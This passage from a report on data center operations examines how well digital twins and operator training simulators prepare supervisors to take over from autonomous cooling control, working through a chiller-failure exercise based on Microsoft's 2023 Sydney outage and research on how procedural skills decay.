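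The blueprint has no instructor's station either. The same person chooses the failure and watches it, so it cannot come as a surprise. The documentation doesn't cover pausing an exercise, adding a second fault or recording what a trainee did and when. The NVIDIA overview lists six kinds of user, from design engineers to reviewers, but not plant operators.

Developers could add these functions, since the code can be modified and partners sell some of the pieces. AVEVA has control-room screens and a process simulator, and ETAP sells an operator trainer for electrical systems. Someone would still have to connect these products and copy the site's own control sequences into the model.

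### Errors in normal operation

A training simulator also needs a model accurate enough to practice on. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of how engineers calibrate a data center twin. The team, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, modeled the data hall and cooling plant of a real site.

They laid out the hall and the plant, and modeled each pump, fan, chiller and tower from its manufacturer's specifications. They then varied the water temperature, air temperature and fan speeds in EnergyPlus, a standard program for simulating buildings, and trained a fast surrogate on the results. Finally they calibrated the twin by adjusting its uncertain parameters, such as the efficiency of a pump, until its predictions came as close as possible to the site's historical records. The usual method, which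 the paper sets out, is to choose the parameters that minimize

Σ (measured value − predicted value)²

over all the records.

After calibration, the average error was 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water, 0.97% for that of the returning air, 1.86% for the cooling plant's total power and 2.89% for the power of the chilled water pumps. If the temperature percentages are based on degrees Celsius, the error for water returning at 25°C would be a little over 0.1°C. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they measured these errors on data they had not used for calibration, which would be a harder test.

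Work on Frontier gave similar results. Jadhav and Liu compared their model with a year of readings taken every 10 minutes and found typical errors of 1.96 to 2.67% across the three branches. An earlier Frontier twin, described in *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (2024), came within 1.4% of the measured power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power its computers use.

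A small percentage error in PUE can mean a large error in overhead, because the computers' power makes up most of the numerator and all of the denominator. At a site where cooling and other overhead add 10% to the computers' power, PUE is 1.10, so a 1.4% error is about 0.015, or 15% of the overhead.

### Why a model can fail when the plant does

These comparisons come mostly from plants that were running normally, so a twin can pass all of them and still be badly wrong about a failure. Heat capacity is the clearest example. Steady temperature readings fit any heat capacity equally well, because they show only that the cooling matches the servers' heat.

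Suppose the 1 MW hall from the previous section has two digital twins. One includes the heat capacity of the air and the racks, 71,600 kJ/°C, and the other includes only that of the air, 3,600 kJ/°C. Both predict the same temperatures in normal operation. If all cooling stops at 24°C, the first predicts that the hall will reach 32°C in about nine and a half minutes, and the second predicts half a minute. Only a supervisor who trained on the first would expect to have time to diagnose the fault.

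Temperatures lag behind changes in server load, and this lag could reveal the true heat capacity, but only if readings are frequent enough to capture it. *A Closed-Loop Thermal Dynamic Model for AI Data Center Cooling Load Simulation* (2026) calculates cooling in one-second steps, but the only measurements available to check it were taken every 15 minutes, at the Marconi100 supercomputer. The processors at Binghamton throttled 35 seconds after their pumps stopped, too quickly for 15-minute readings to track. Cundall's live test was a more relevant check, but it covered only the storage tanks.

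An equation that works well in normal operation may also stop applying outside it. The formula for the temperature of Frontier's return water contains no heat capacity, so it gives the temperature at which the water settles but not how long that takes. In the formula, halving the flow doubles the temperature rise, and stopping the pumps gives an infinite temperature, whereas the real water would warm at a finite rate. The model also holds each branch's share of the flow constant, so it cannot show how water redistributes when one branch's pump fails. Jadhav and Liu built the model to find efficient settings for a plant running steadily, so these limits are not faults in their work.

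Cleaning calibration data can remove the records most useful for simulating failures. Before calibration, Jadhav and Liu discarded sensor anomalies, maintenance shutdowns and every record with a total flow below 30 kg/s. This left 47,186 of the 52,560 records that a full year of 10-minute readings would contain. The flow cutoff makes sense for a model of normal operation, but a pump failure would produce the kind of low-flow record it excludes.

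Even uncleaned records would contain few failures. Zhang and colleagues point out that historical data from routine control cover a narrow range of conditions, because safety limits keep operators from exploring the rest. They address this by building physical laws into the model, and Jadhav and Liu argue that physics-based twins perform better than purely data-driven ones in conditions outside the historical range. The argument is sound, since energy balances also hold during a failure, but physical laws help only with the processes that the modeler included.

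Simulated leak data can leave out many kinds of failure. *Smart IoT-Based Leak Forecasting and Detection for Energy-Efficient Liquid Cooling* (2025) trained its detection models on seven days of synthetic data in which seals wore out gradually. The paper lists sudden ruptures, disconnected tubes and pump cavitation, in which vapor bubbles form in the coolant and can damage the pump, among its omissions. A simulator based on that data would prepare staff for slow leaks, which leave the most time to respond.

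### Drift and missing sensors

A twin that is accurate when calibrated may become less accurate as the facility changes. Heat exchangers get dirty, technicians replace pumps with different models, and staff install new racks where the plan shows empty floor. Talib lists this model drift among the risks of continuously updated twins, along with wrong assumptions and incomplete readings.

The surrogate model in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicted the power of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling equipment throughout 2023 with no noticeable drift, even in periods of low load and maintenance. But this result covers only total power at one closely monitored site, and predictions of total power can stay accurate while predictions of individual temperatures go wrong. A commercial hall whose customers keep moving equipment in and out probably changes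 faster than Frontier does.

Zhang and colleagues propose correcting drift by recalibrating continuously as new readings arrive, but this can introduce another error. If the chilled water sensor reads three degrees too cold, as in the earlier takeover example, recalibration may adjust the chiller model until it matches the false reading. The twin would then show the same wrong temperature as the screen. O'Brien notes that a mismatch between a twin and the real facility can expose a hidden fault in equipment or sensors, but constant recalibration could erase the mismatch. An operator could avoid this by keeping an older calibration for comparison and checking the main sensors by hand before each update.

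Where sensors are missing, software has to estimate the values. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, the software removes outliers, fills in missing values and then estimates the plant's unmeasured conditions from the rest of the data. These estimates work well when conditions change slowly. During a failure, though, a real jump in temperature can look like an outlier, and the software may fill in readings for a sensor that has lost power based on how the hall behaved an hour earlier. A simulator that shows only clean, complete data would also give supervisors no practice recognizing the bad readings they will see in the plant.

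### Training control agents in the twin

Vendors already use twins to train software rather than operators. Talib describes how NVIDIA's partners, including Phaidra and Emerald AI, train and test AI agents in the twin before using them at a real site. The agents can try thousands of settings, including bad ones, without overheating any servers.

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score and gradually favors those that score well. The score rewarded low energy use and penalized breaches of temperature and humidity limits. They trained many agents, discarded those that wasted energy or broke the limits, and kept the rest in a library. In the full design, agents in the library propose actions for current conditions, the twin simulates each one, and the software moves any unsafe action to the nearest safe one. An expert may then approve,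 change or reject the choice.

In the twin, the best agent used 4.09% less energy than standard rules and stayed within the limits throughout. The team did not measure either result in the real plant. An agent that controlled only the air handlers saved 3.08%. The gap between the two agents, about one percentage point, is smaller than the twin's average error of 1.86% for total plant power. Some of that error cancels when both agents run in the same twin, but the ranking could still change at the real site.

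The paper also gives a bound, from earlier work on reinforcement learning, on how far an agent's score in a model can differ from its score in reality. One term of that bound is

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward for a single step, α is the model's largest error in predicting the next step under any conditions, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The highest total score an agent can earn is R/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, a common choice, an α of only half a percent makes this one term about as large as the highest possible score, and the bound then guarantees almost nothing. Because α covers every condition, a single badly modeled failure is enough to cause this. Zhang and colleagues argue that adding physical laws makes α smaller, but they also write that a complete theory is still missing and that the method needs testing at more real sites.

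Testing an agent in a twin therefore shows how it behaves under the conditions the twin reproduces well, which are mostly the normal ones. The supervisor has to take over under the other conditions, which the twin reproduces less well. If the supervisor trained in the same twin, the agent and the supervisor could share the twin's errors.

### Cost and likely adopters

Uptime Institute's analysts have consistently said that most operators will not have a twin like this soon, even as the simulations have become faster. In July 2025 O'Brien judged advanced twin simulations impractical for most organizations for the foreseeable future and expected them to appeal only to the largest, especially those planning campuses of several gigawatts. O'Brien considered ordinary physics simulations on standard processors more feasible for design and retrofits, and lighter optimization software more feasible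 for daily operation.

A year later, O'Brien wrote that the cost of engineering simulation had fallen sharply but that few operators used it day to day. Omniverse DSX was still likely to be uneconomic for most of them. The blueprint also relies on a repeatable design, while many operators run halls of different ages with equipment from many manufacturers, so someone would have to model each hall separately. Operators would also have to invest in better data, because a twin built from outdated drawings is inaccurate from the start.

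The companies most likely to buy a full twin are therefore the very large ones that already run autonomous cooling, and they may well have the staff to turn it into a training simulator. Smaller operators that buy autonomous control as a finished product would need to practice takeovers just as much, but would have no detailed model to practice on. O'Brien sees a market for software that fills this gap.

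## Simulators built to train operators

ETAP, a Schneider Electric subsidiary, makes an operator trainer that covers only the power path. Autonomous control mostly runs cooling, for which the nearest equivalents are a university prototype and process software from other industries.

### An electrical trainer, step by step

Schneider Electric's *Operator Training Simulation (IEC)* (2023) describes a training simulator that combines EcoStruxure Power Operation, the electrical monitoring and control system that staff use every day, with ETAP's simulation engine, which models the electrical network.

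Meters, breakers, protection relays, transfer switches and UPS units send their readings to the live Power Operation system, including voltages, currents, loads and whether each breaker is open, closed or pulled out of its cabinet. Power Operation passes the readings to the ETAP engine over OPC UA, a standard protocol for exchanging data between industrial software from different makers. The engine combines them with a single-line diagram, an electrical map of the site that also stores the characteristics of each piece of equipment. An exercise can therefore start from the site's actual loads and breaker positions.

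Each trainee works on a separate copy of Power Operation, restored from a backup of the production system, so the diagrams and buttons match the ones used on shift. When a trainee opens a breaker in the copy, the command goes to the ETAP engine instead of the switchgear. The engine calculates how the current redistributes and the equipment responds, and the result appears on the trainee's screen as if it had come from the plant.

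Power Operation time-stamps everything the trainee does, and the ETAP server time-stamps every change that follows. After the session, the software merges the two records into a report on each trainee's steps. Schneider recommends that both clocks be accurate to within a millisecond. Electrical protection acts in a fraction of a second, so if the clocks are badly matched, the log could show a breaker tripping before the command that caused it.

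Schneider lists the situations that someone has to script in advance: a utility outage, generator tests, motor starts, electrical faults, contingency plans and the sequence for restoring power. ETAP's *Operator Training Simulator* also lets an instructor inject events during an exercise, change the simulation's speed, play back the trainee's actions and use the logs to certify staff. According to ETAP (2025), the playback can also show how the system would have behaved if the trainee had acted differently.

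This trainer lets trainees practice most of a manual takeover after an electrical fault. They have to notice the alarm on familiar screens, work out which part of the network has failed, send commands, and bring the load back in the right order. It can't teach them to operate a breaker by hand. At sites where the EPMS only monitors, supervisors would also practice commands that their real screens don't offer. Because the screens come from a backup, someone has to refresh them after each change to the plant, or trainees will learn an old layout.

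The companies' figures for the benefits are sales claims. ETAP says its simulator can save "hundreds, thousands or millions of dollars," a range too wide to test, and neither company reports a trial that compared trained and untrained operators. Neither company names a data center operator as a user. The only user ETAP names on its product page is ADNOC, the state oil company of Abu Dhabi, which trains staff for its electrical networks, turbines and generators.

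Electrical training also leaves out cooling, the part of the plant that has recently caused the most trouble. When lightning cut the utility supply to Microsoft's West US 2 region in May 2026, the generators started and powered the servers as designed. But some of the cooling equipment faulted and went into a protective lockout, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. A supervisor who had rehearsed a utility outage on an electrical trainer would have found the cooling failure unfamiliar.

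### A cooling model behind real controls

Kang, Velazquez and Kane (2024) connected a simulated building to real building management software in *Building Operations Emulator*. Their emulator uses EnergyPlus, the simulation program that Zhang and colleagues used for their data center twin. EnergyPlus normally runs a whole simulated year without interruption, but the emulator also uses Alfalfa, a web service from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory that lets a user read values and send commands while the simulation runs.

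The trainee works in Niagara, a commercial BMS package, which connects to the simulation through BACnet, the standard protocol building controllers use to exchange readings and commands. Alfalfa presents each simulated temperature and setpoint as a BACnet point, so Niagara treats the model as it would a real building. If the trainee lowers a setpoint, Niagara sends the new value to Alfalfa, EnergyPlus calculates the next step, and the new temperatures and energy use appear on the screen. The emulator can run in real time, faster or slower.

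The published version models a one-story office in Denver, about 28 by 18 meters. Its only exercise is pre-cooling, in which the trainee cools the building early so it uses less electricity in the hottest hours. One undergraduate tested it and moved 5 to 10% of the demand, about 1.2 kWh, out of the peak. This shows that the connection works, but is little evidence of what operators learn from it.

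The emulator lets trainees practice two steps of a takeover. They act through real BMS software, and they see how slowly a building responds, which they need to know to stabilize a plant without overshooting. They don't practice noticing or diagnosing faults, because nothing in the exercise breaks. Kang and colleagues note that the usual hands-on trainers, which are panels of real sensors and controllers, teach technicians to find a bad actuator but don't simulate how a building responds.

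A data center could replace the office with a model of its own halls and chillers. Alfalfa's smallest time step is one minute, which is short enough for a chilled water loop but too long for liquid-cooled racks that overheat in seconds. The model would also need the protective logic inside the chillers added, because that logic keeps a plant from restarting.

Dynamic process simulators already handle this kind of detail. AVEVA's Dynamic Simulation, which comes from the process industries, calculates how pressure, flow and temperature change in each pipe, pump and vessel. Engineers can attach a copy of the plant's control logic and screens, and an instructor can then trip a pump or jam a valve. With a good model of the cooling plant, operators could practice every step except the manual work at the equipment. But refineries and chemical plants keep much the same layout for decades, so they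 can spread the cost of a detailed model over many years of training, while a data hall that changes its racks every few years has less time to recover it.

### Real controllers and virtual plant rooms

In all of these systems, the plant's controllers can be simulated too. ETAP calls its version software-in-the-loop and advertises that it needs no hardware. The alternative, *hardware-in-the-loop testing*, connects a real controller to a simulated plant. A computer generates the sensor signals, reads the commands the controller sends back, and calculates how the plant would respond. Kang and colleagues did this on a small scale when they connected their emulator to a physical training panel.

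Engineers mostly use the method to find errors in controllers before installing them. Supervisors can also train on the same rig, and its large advantage over a simulated controller is that the real one reproduces behavior its documentation leaves out. Trainees can practice diagnosing odd behavior, choosing between automatic and manual modes, and handing control back to a controller that may not accept it. The rig is expensive because the site needs a spare of each controller. It also reproduces only the faults that its signals can trigger, so a controller that misbehaves when its own supply voltage dips will appear to work normally on a rig with a steady supply.

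Virtual-reality training can teach the physical side of a response, such as which door leads to the pumps, which panel has the reset switch, and in what order to close the valves. This helps people who have never seen a locked-out chiller up close. If the course follows a fixed script, the virtual plant doesn't get hotter while the trainee hesitates, so the trainee can't learn to stabilize it. A desktop course that walks a trainee through a procedure is cheaper and easier to repeat, but the trainee knows the fault from the outset and never has to notice or diagnose it.

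### What happened in Sydney

Enough is known about Microsoft's outage in Sydney on August 30, 2023 to build a complete exercise from it. Lightning struck electrical equipment 18 miles away and caused a brief voltage sag, which shut down chillers in several data centers at 08:41 UTC, early evening in Sydney. Some restarted by themselves, but staff had to go up to the roofs and reset 13 by hand, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Staffing levels*.

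The last five of the 13 chillers served two adjacent data halls. Those halls had seven chillers, five running and two on standby, and needed at least four. iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*, citing Microsoft's preliminary review, reported that all five running chillers stopped and only one standby unit started. The five did not restart because their pumps never received the run signal that the chillers should have sent. Microsoft raised the fault with the manufacturer.

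The team worked through the campus one data center at a time. By the time it reached the last five chillers, the water in their loop was so hot that the chillers' protection blocked a restart. Brent Ozar Unlimited's *Why Australian Azure SQL DBs Went Down for 8+ Hours* (2023) gives the main times. Monitors detected storage and database failures at 10:30. By 11:15, repeated attempts to restart the chillers had failed, and at 11:34 staff decided to shut down the servers in both halls. With the servers off, the water cooled, and the chillers were running again at 12:12. Heat damaged some storage hardware, and it took until September 3 to fully restore all services.

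Microsoft revised its explanation between its two reviews, which Global-Roam's *Operational Incident beginning 20:40 on Wed 30 Aug 2023* (2023) dates to September 2 and September 21. In the first, Microsoft said the night team of three was too small to restart the chillers in time and increased it to seven. In the second, it said the count of three had left out some of the staff on site, and the team would have been large enough if it had started with the halls under the heaviest load. Microsoft has since added that order to its emergency procedure and updated the software that should have restarted the chillers.

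Similar failures keep happening. w.media's *‘Thermal Event’ at Microsoft Azure data center causes an outage* reports that a power sag took all the cooling units offline at a site in Western Europe in November 2025. According to Google Cloud (2026), a three-millisecond voltage drop in July 2026 set off a cooling failure that interrupted three services in one of its European zones for almost 15 hours.

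A fixed sequence, not an AI system, failed in Sydney. A takeover exercise could instead have autonomous control choose how many chillers run and how cold the water is.

### The starting state and the fault

The exercise keeps Microsoft's numbers for the chillers and staff. Microsoft did not publish the load or water volume, so the other figures are assumptions that a site would replace with its own.

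Each of the two halls produces 1 MW of heat. Seven chillers can remove 500 kW each, and five of them are running. The water leaves the plant at 18°C, and the air entering the servers is six degrees warmer. The air and racks of the two halls store about 143,000 kJ/°C, and the 40 cubic meters of water in the loop add about 168,000. The pumps that carry water to the halls stay on throughout. The chillers will not start if the water is above 30°C. Eight more chillers serve lightly loaded buildings elsewhere on the campus. Three technicians work as one team and need six minutes for each chiller, including the walk. Six minutes is within the range Trane gives for restarts.

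The session begins with an ordinary hour in which the trainee makes routine checks. Some sessions should contain no fault at all, because a trainee who knows that something will break watches the screens far more closely than anyone does on a normal night. The instructor then triggers the sag. All five chillers stop, one standby unit starts, the other fails, and the eight chillers elsewhere also stop. The remaining chiller removes 500 kW of the 2,000 kW, so the heat balance gives

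1,500 kW ÷ 311,000 kJ/°C ≈ 0.29°C per minute

The water reaches 30°C after about 41 minutes. By comparison, protective shutdowns in West US 2 began 26 minutes after the power failed, and the first service failures in Sydney came after 109 minutes.

### First run: autonomous control announces its failure

An alarm on the BMS shows that autonomous control has stopped and the fixed sequence is running. Thirteen chillers across the campus are in fault. The EPMS shows a short voltage dip, then normal power. The supply temperature has begun to rise. On the page for each stopped chiller, the start command is on and the pump is off.

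The supervisor first has to work out why the pumps are off. If a pump starts on a direct command, the pump works and the run signal is missing, so waiting for the automatic sequence to retry won't help. The supervisor then has to take the chillers out of automatic control and send the team to the roof. If this takes the five minutes assumed earlier for a good response, the important decision is where the team goes first.

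If the team works through the campus building by building, as in Sydney, it spends 48 minutes on the other eight chillers and reaches these halls at minute 53, when their chillers have been locked out for 12 minutes. The supervisor then has to shut down the servers. Even if all of them are off by minute 55, the one working chiller needs about 40 minutes to bring the water back to 30°C. The real plant took 38 minutes, but the match may be luck because so many inputs were assumed.

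If the team goes to these halls first, it restarts the third chiller at minute 23. Cooling then matches the load, and the water peaks at about 23°C. A fourth restart begins to cool it. The other buildings wait longer, which is acceptable only because the exercise gives them light loads. A harder version could put a dense hall in one of them, so the trainee must check the loads instead of remembering the answer.

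The supervisor can also shut down half the servers at minute 5, which cuts the shortfall from 1,500 to 500 kW and extends the window to nearly two hours. Even the building-by-building order then works, but customers lose a megawatt of computing that the better order would have kept running.

An instructor can make the exercise harder by adding a second sag. In August 2026, a second power fluctuation hit a data center in Phoenix about 25 minutes after the first and set off cascading chiller failures, according to 1GServers, a hosting company with servers there. Planned work on a cooling tower made the failure worse. In the exercise, a second sag at minute 25 would stop the chillers that the team had just restarted. The supervisor would have to decide whether to send the team back to the chillers or shed load immediately.

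### Second run: autonomous control fails silently

The plant fault is the same, but the sag also freezes the link that carries readings from the chillers. Autonomous control keeps working from the last values it received. The BMS shows five chillers running, water at 18°C, automatic mode and no alarms.

Supervisors often have to work from indirect signs. Microsoft has written that monitoring in large cloud data centers mostly detects the effects of a failure through the EPMS or the building automation system, partly because the equipment comes from many vendors who supply limited information. Here the clearest sign is on the EPMS, which has its own meters and shows that the chillers' power draw has dropped by about three quarters, while the BMS still shows five of them running. The temperature trend is a second sign, because it has become a perfectly straight line and real readings always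 waver a little.

A supervisor who compares the two systems could discover the fault within minutes, but one who trusts the BMS learns of it at about minute 28, when the hall's own sensors, which use a separate link, read above 32°C and set off an alarm. Even if the team then goes straight to these halls, it starts at minute 33 and restarts only one chiller before the water passes 30°C and the rest lock out. To keep the chillers available, the team would have to start by minute 29.

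Late discovery therefore changes the correct response. At minute 33 the supervisor should shut down half the servers while the team climbs to the roof. The water then peaks at about 28°C and the chillers restart, although the air entering the servers still running is above its usual limit. A trainee who repeats the order that was right in the first run will lose both halls.

| Run | What the supervisor does | Result |
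|---|---|---|
| Announced | Sends the team building by building | Lockout at minute 41; servers must go off |
| Announced | Sends the team to the loaded halls first | Water peaks at 23°C; servers stay on |
| Announced | Goes building by building, but sheds half the load at minute 5 | Water peaks at 25°C; 1 MW of computing lost |
| Silent, found at minute 28 | Sends the team to the loaded halls first | Lockout at about minute 43; servers must go off |
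| Silent, found at minute 28 | Does the same, and sheds half the load at minute 33 | Water peaks at 28°C; 1 MW of computing lost |

Real operators have depended on signs outside the cooling system. Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US lost all its chillers and water pumps in August 2025 after a UPS failed. Staff noticed the problem when the diesel generators started, according to the laboratory's *Time Meeting 9-02-2025* (2025). A voltage sag lasting a fraction of a second may not start the generators, so the silent run leaves out that clue. In experiments in other fields, practice with failing automation helped people catch later failures. This is the main reason to include the silent run.

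### Scoring

The simulator can automatically record when the fault began, when the trainee first opened the right page or called for a check, when the team left for the roof, and when the temperature stopped rising. These times show how much of a delay came from noticing the fault, diagnosing it and acting on it, which need different training.

In the incident covered by Microsoft's West US 2 review, the power failed at 04:14 and thermal alerts came at 04:24. Staff began diagnosing and resetting the cooling equipment by hand at 04:31, seven minutes after the alerts, and protective shutdowns began at 04:40. Five minutes for the whole response is therefore a demanding target for a trainee. Diagnosis can also take far longer than anything in the exercise. In 2020, air handlers in two rooms in Central India stopped when the site switched to generators. The fault began at 11:25 and staff took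 until 16:31 to work around it, according to Microsoft's *Azure の状態の履歴*, a Japanese-language page of its outage history.

The peak water temperature and the amount of computing lost measure the outcome. An instructor should score decisions separately, since a trainee can pick the right hall by luck. In the announced run, the instructor checks whether the trainee looked at the loads before sending the team. In the silent run, the instructor mainly checks whether the trainee compared the BMS with the EPMS. False alarms should also count, because shutting down a megawatt of servers in a session with no fault is an expensive mistake.

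Simulator training should measure delay after a lockout separately. Running servers heat the water three times as fast as the single chiller can cool it once the servers are off, so each minute of delay adds three minutes to the wait before the chillers can restart. In Sydney, 19 minutes passed between the last failed restarts and the decision to shut down.

The exercise ends only when the trainee has handed control back to the software. In the silent run, the easiest step to miss is repairing the frozen link. If the trainee forgets it, the software resumes control while still reading 18°C.

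### The debrief

The instructor first asks the trainee to describe what happened from memory. This shows what the trainee believed at each point, which the log can't record. They then replay the session alongside the true state of the plant. In the silent run, the trainee sees the real water temperature climbing beside the flat line that the screen showed, and can mark when the readings from the two systems first differed.

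Next they rerun the exercise with one decision changed, as ETAP's playback allows for electrical faults. The simulator can also test Microsoft's two explanations of the Sydney outage. With three technicians and the original order, the halls are lost. With seven technicians in two teams and the same order, staff reach these halls at minute 29 and the water peaks at about 29°C, one degree short of lockout. With three technicians and the heaviest load first, it peaks at 23°C. On these assumptions, either more staff or a better order would have saved the halls, but the better order leaves much more margin and costs nothing. Ron Davis of Uptime Institute told Data Center Dynamics that a well-developed live drill might have helped the Sydney staff or shown that the site needed more people.

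Changes to the written procedure come last. After the West US 2 outage, Microsoft promised clearer documented steps for restoring cooling and a review of the protection logic, which had locked equipment out instead of letting it run at reduced capacity. An operator could try both changes on the simulator before adopting them. If a chiller ran at half power instead of locking out, all the timings in the exercise would change, and supervisors would have to learn the new ones.

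Bainbridge's warning about faults that nobody has thought of applies here too. The exercise includes a missing pump signal only because Microsoft found one. Before August 2023, an instructor would probably have assumed that a chiller starts its own pump. Instructors can partly compensate by changing the reason the chillers fail to restart, using a missing signal in one session, a tripped breaker in another and a closed valve in a third. Trainees then learn to check whether water is moving before they diagnose the cause.

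## What practice does for skills that are rarely used

A supervisor who works through the Sydney exercise will probably cope if the chillers fail the next day. Coping will be harder if they fail after eleven months in which autonomous control has run the cooling without trouble. Uptime Institute wrote in July 2026 that direct research on skill decay in data centers "remains limited," so the evidence on how long practice lasts has to come from other fields. Most of it comes from students running simulated process plants, and some from hospitals.

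### Why unused skills become hard to retrieve

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, start from the psychologist Robert Bjork's "new theory of disuse," which holds that a learned skill stays in long-term memory but the person can lose access to it. Access depends on how recently and how often the person has used the skill, and using one routine makes competing routines harder to recall. Acknowledging alarms and adjusting setpoints every day would therefore make it harder for a supervisor to recall the steps for restarting a locked-out chiller. The theory also suggests why a short refresher might be enough, since it only has to restore access to something the person already knows.

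*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (2022) reviewed 58 studies, about half of them from process plants or the military. It found that people forget a procedure fastest when it has many separate steps that they must carry out in a set order and on time. They retain continuous tasks, such as steering, for longer, and they remember facts well. People who learned a task more thoroughly at first also retain more of it.

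A manual takeover requires both factual knowledge and procedural skill. A supervisor will probably remember for years that a chiller won't start when its water is too hot, because that is a fact. Restarting the chiller takes a timed series of separate steps, which is the kind of skill people lose first. The supervisor may therefore explain the procedure correctly but make mistakes when performing it.

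The pattern has exceptions. In one project that the review covers, the skill that faded most was simple, standardized and the one operators had the most experience with. Nobody could explain why it faded even though they had practiced it in refreshers.

### Three experiments with a plant start-up

Frank and Kluge, psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum, recruited 240 engineering students between October 2014 and December 2015, 80 for each of three experiments. The students learned to start up WaTrSim, a simulated plant that separates waste water into clean water and gas. They had three minutes to complete 13 steps, such as setting a valve to a certain flow, waiting until a tank held 200 liters, and switching on a heater. Every 50 seconds they also had to report the level of one tank, much as an operator must monitor the rest of the plant.

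The first experiment used this fixed sequence. In the second, the students then had to read the heater temperatures and choose between two sets of further steps. In the third, they had to watch another tank during the start-up and change a flow and a heater setting when that tank became too full or too empty. The second and third tasks had a four-minute limit.

Training took two hours. The students explored the simulator, then started the plant four times with a manual and four times without one. Frank and Kluge kept only the students who produced enough gas in at least one of the unaided runs, which left 226 of the 240.

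A week later, the practice group started the plant four more times with the manual at hand. The test group made a single attempt, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on it. The rehearsal group worked at a computer without operating the plant, putting the steps in order, filling in gaps and looking for errors in a written procedure. The fourth group had no refresher. After another week, all the students started the plant without help, and only the first attempt counted.

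Frank and Kluge reported errors as a share of the mistakes a student could have made:

| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Sequence with a choice | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Mental rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Out of 15 possible mistakes in the fixed sequence, the practice group made about four and the group without a refresher made about eight. At the end of the original training, the groups' average error rates had ranged from 11 to 27%. Practice came closest to maintaining the original level, but the students who practiced still made more mistakes than they had two weeks earlier.

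When Frank and Kluge pooled the three experiments, students who had a refresher clearly did better than those who had none, and practice clearly worked better than the test. The individual experiments were less consistent. In the second, the three refresher groups together did not make reliably fewer mistakes than the group without a refresher. That was also the only experiment in which practice led to reliably fewer mistakes than the test. Each group had about 19 students, so a single experiment could easily miss a real difference.

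Gas output fell more steeply. In the fixed sequence, students without a refresher fell from 337 liters at the end of training to 83 liters two weeks later, while the practice group fell from 329 to 207. In the task with a choice, the practice group produced 106 liters and the test group 160, a difference that could be due to chance. The rehearsal group averaged less than one liter. However, gas output exaggerates the loss of skill, because a student who gets stuck before the last step produces none.

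Practice may have beaten testing simply because it involved more repetition, since the practice group had four runs with a manual and the test group had one. Frank and Kluge concluded that no single method is best. They leaned toward the test, which takes less time, but warned that it might lead to more mistakes. In a plant where one wrong step can lock out a chiller, avoiding mistakes seems more important than saving time.

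Two earlier experiments on the same simulator, each with 68 students, showed the same gap between skill and knowledge. Students who repeated or demonstrated the start-up kept the skill, though demonstrating it took more mental effort. Those who rehearsed it in their heads or answered questions about it kept their knowledge but lost some of the skill. If data center staff respond in the same way, an annual online course on emergency procedures would maintain their knowledge of the procedures, but they would still lose some of their skill at restarting the plant.

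This work has several limits, most of which Frank and Kluge state. The participants were students who had never run a plant, and the gaps lasted only weeks. Experienced operators would probably lose less skill, although Frank and Kluge note that job experience does not prevent the loss entirely. Real start-ups can take hours or days. The students also took the final test on the simulator they had trained on, so the study did not test whether their skills transfer to a real plant.

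### Stress and unfamiliar faults

Supervisors have to take over while managers and customers wait for news. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) tested whether that kind of pressure undoes training. They taught 76 engineering students the fixed start-up sequence and gave about half of them a practice refresher a week later. At the final session, about half of each group first did a mock job interview and counted backward in steps of 17, on camera, in front of two unfriendly judges in white coats. Their levels of the stress hormone cortisol roughly doubled. The others did similar tasks with no audience.

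| Group | Gas on first attempt | Tank readings reported, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Refresher, no stress | 257 liters | 3.0 |
| Refresher, stress | 276 liters | 2.4 |
| No refresher, no stress | 127 liters | 2.1 |
| No refresher, stress | 150 liters | 1.6 |

The refresher nearly doubled output, and stress did not reduce it. But stress made students neglect the tank they were supposed to watch, and the refresher did not prevent this. A supervisor under pressure might likewise restart the chillers correctly but miss an alarm from another building. The judges left before the students started the plant, so a manager who phones every few minutes during the restart could be more disruptive.

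By the third attempt, the groups without a refresher had caught up. They still had the skill and recovered it quickly, as the theory of disuse predicts. In a data center, though, operators may get only one attempt. During the announced failure in the Sydney exercise, a team that started with the wrong building had no time to try again.

In *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, Frank and Kluge studied how people handle a new fault. They analyzed 33 students who had learned to start up a plant and had no refresher. Two weeks later, the students' output on that start-up had fallen from 383 to 56 liters. They then had to run the plant for eight minutes with reduced waste water deliveries and one inlet closed for the first four. They produced 338 liters on average, but individual results ranged from 0 to 948 liters.

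Students who scored higher on a general intelligence test did better on the new fault (a correlation of 0.39), but memory test scores did not reliably predict performance. Because none of these students had a refresher, the experiment does not show whether practice would have helped them. It suggests, however, that remembering a procedure well is not enough when the procedure no longer fits the fault.

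According to the 2022 review, people who learned how the parts of a system affect one another performed accurately after a gap in practice and could also handle new situations. Drilling the steps did not necessarily have that effect. Watching videos of good and bad responses did not slow skill decay but did help people with an unfamiliar problem. Both results fit Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

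In the closest test on future plant workers, *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) gave 24 trainee chemical technicians a short virtual reality refresher on emergency skills. Over three measurements, the trainees made fewer errors and responded faster. In a second study, 45 participants had three game-like teamwork sessions at their workplace and used teamwork skills more often afterward. The chemical industry is a better match for data centers than aviation because it has no standard refresher of the kind airlines use. But the groups were small, and people who repeat an assessment often improve partly because they have seen it before.

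### After months and years

A gap of two weeks is short compared with the time between serious cooling failures. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills that involve movement. People who did not use a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. A person can therefore still work quickly after losing much of the accuracy they gained in training, which is risky at a switchboard.

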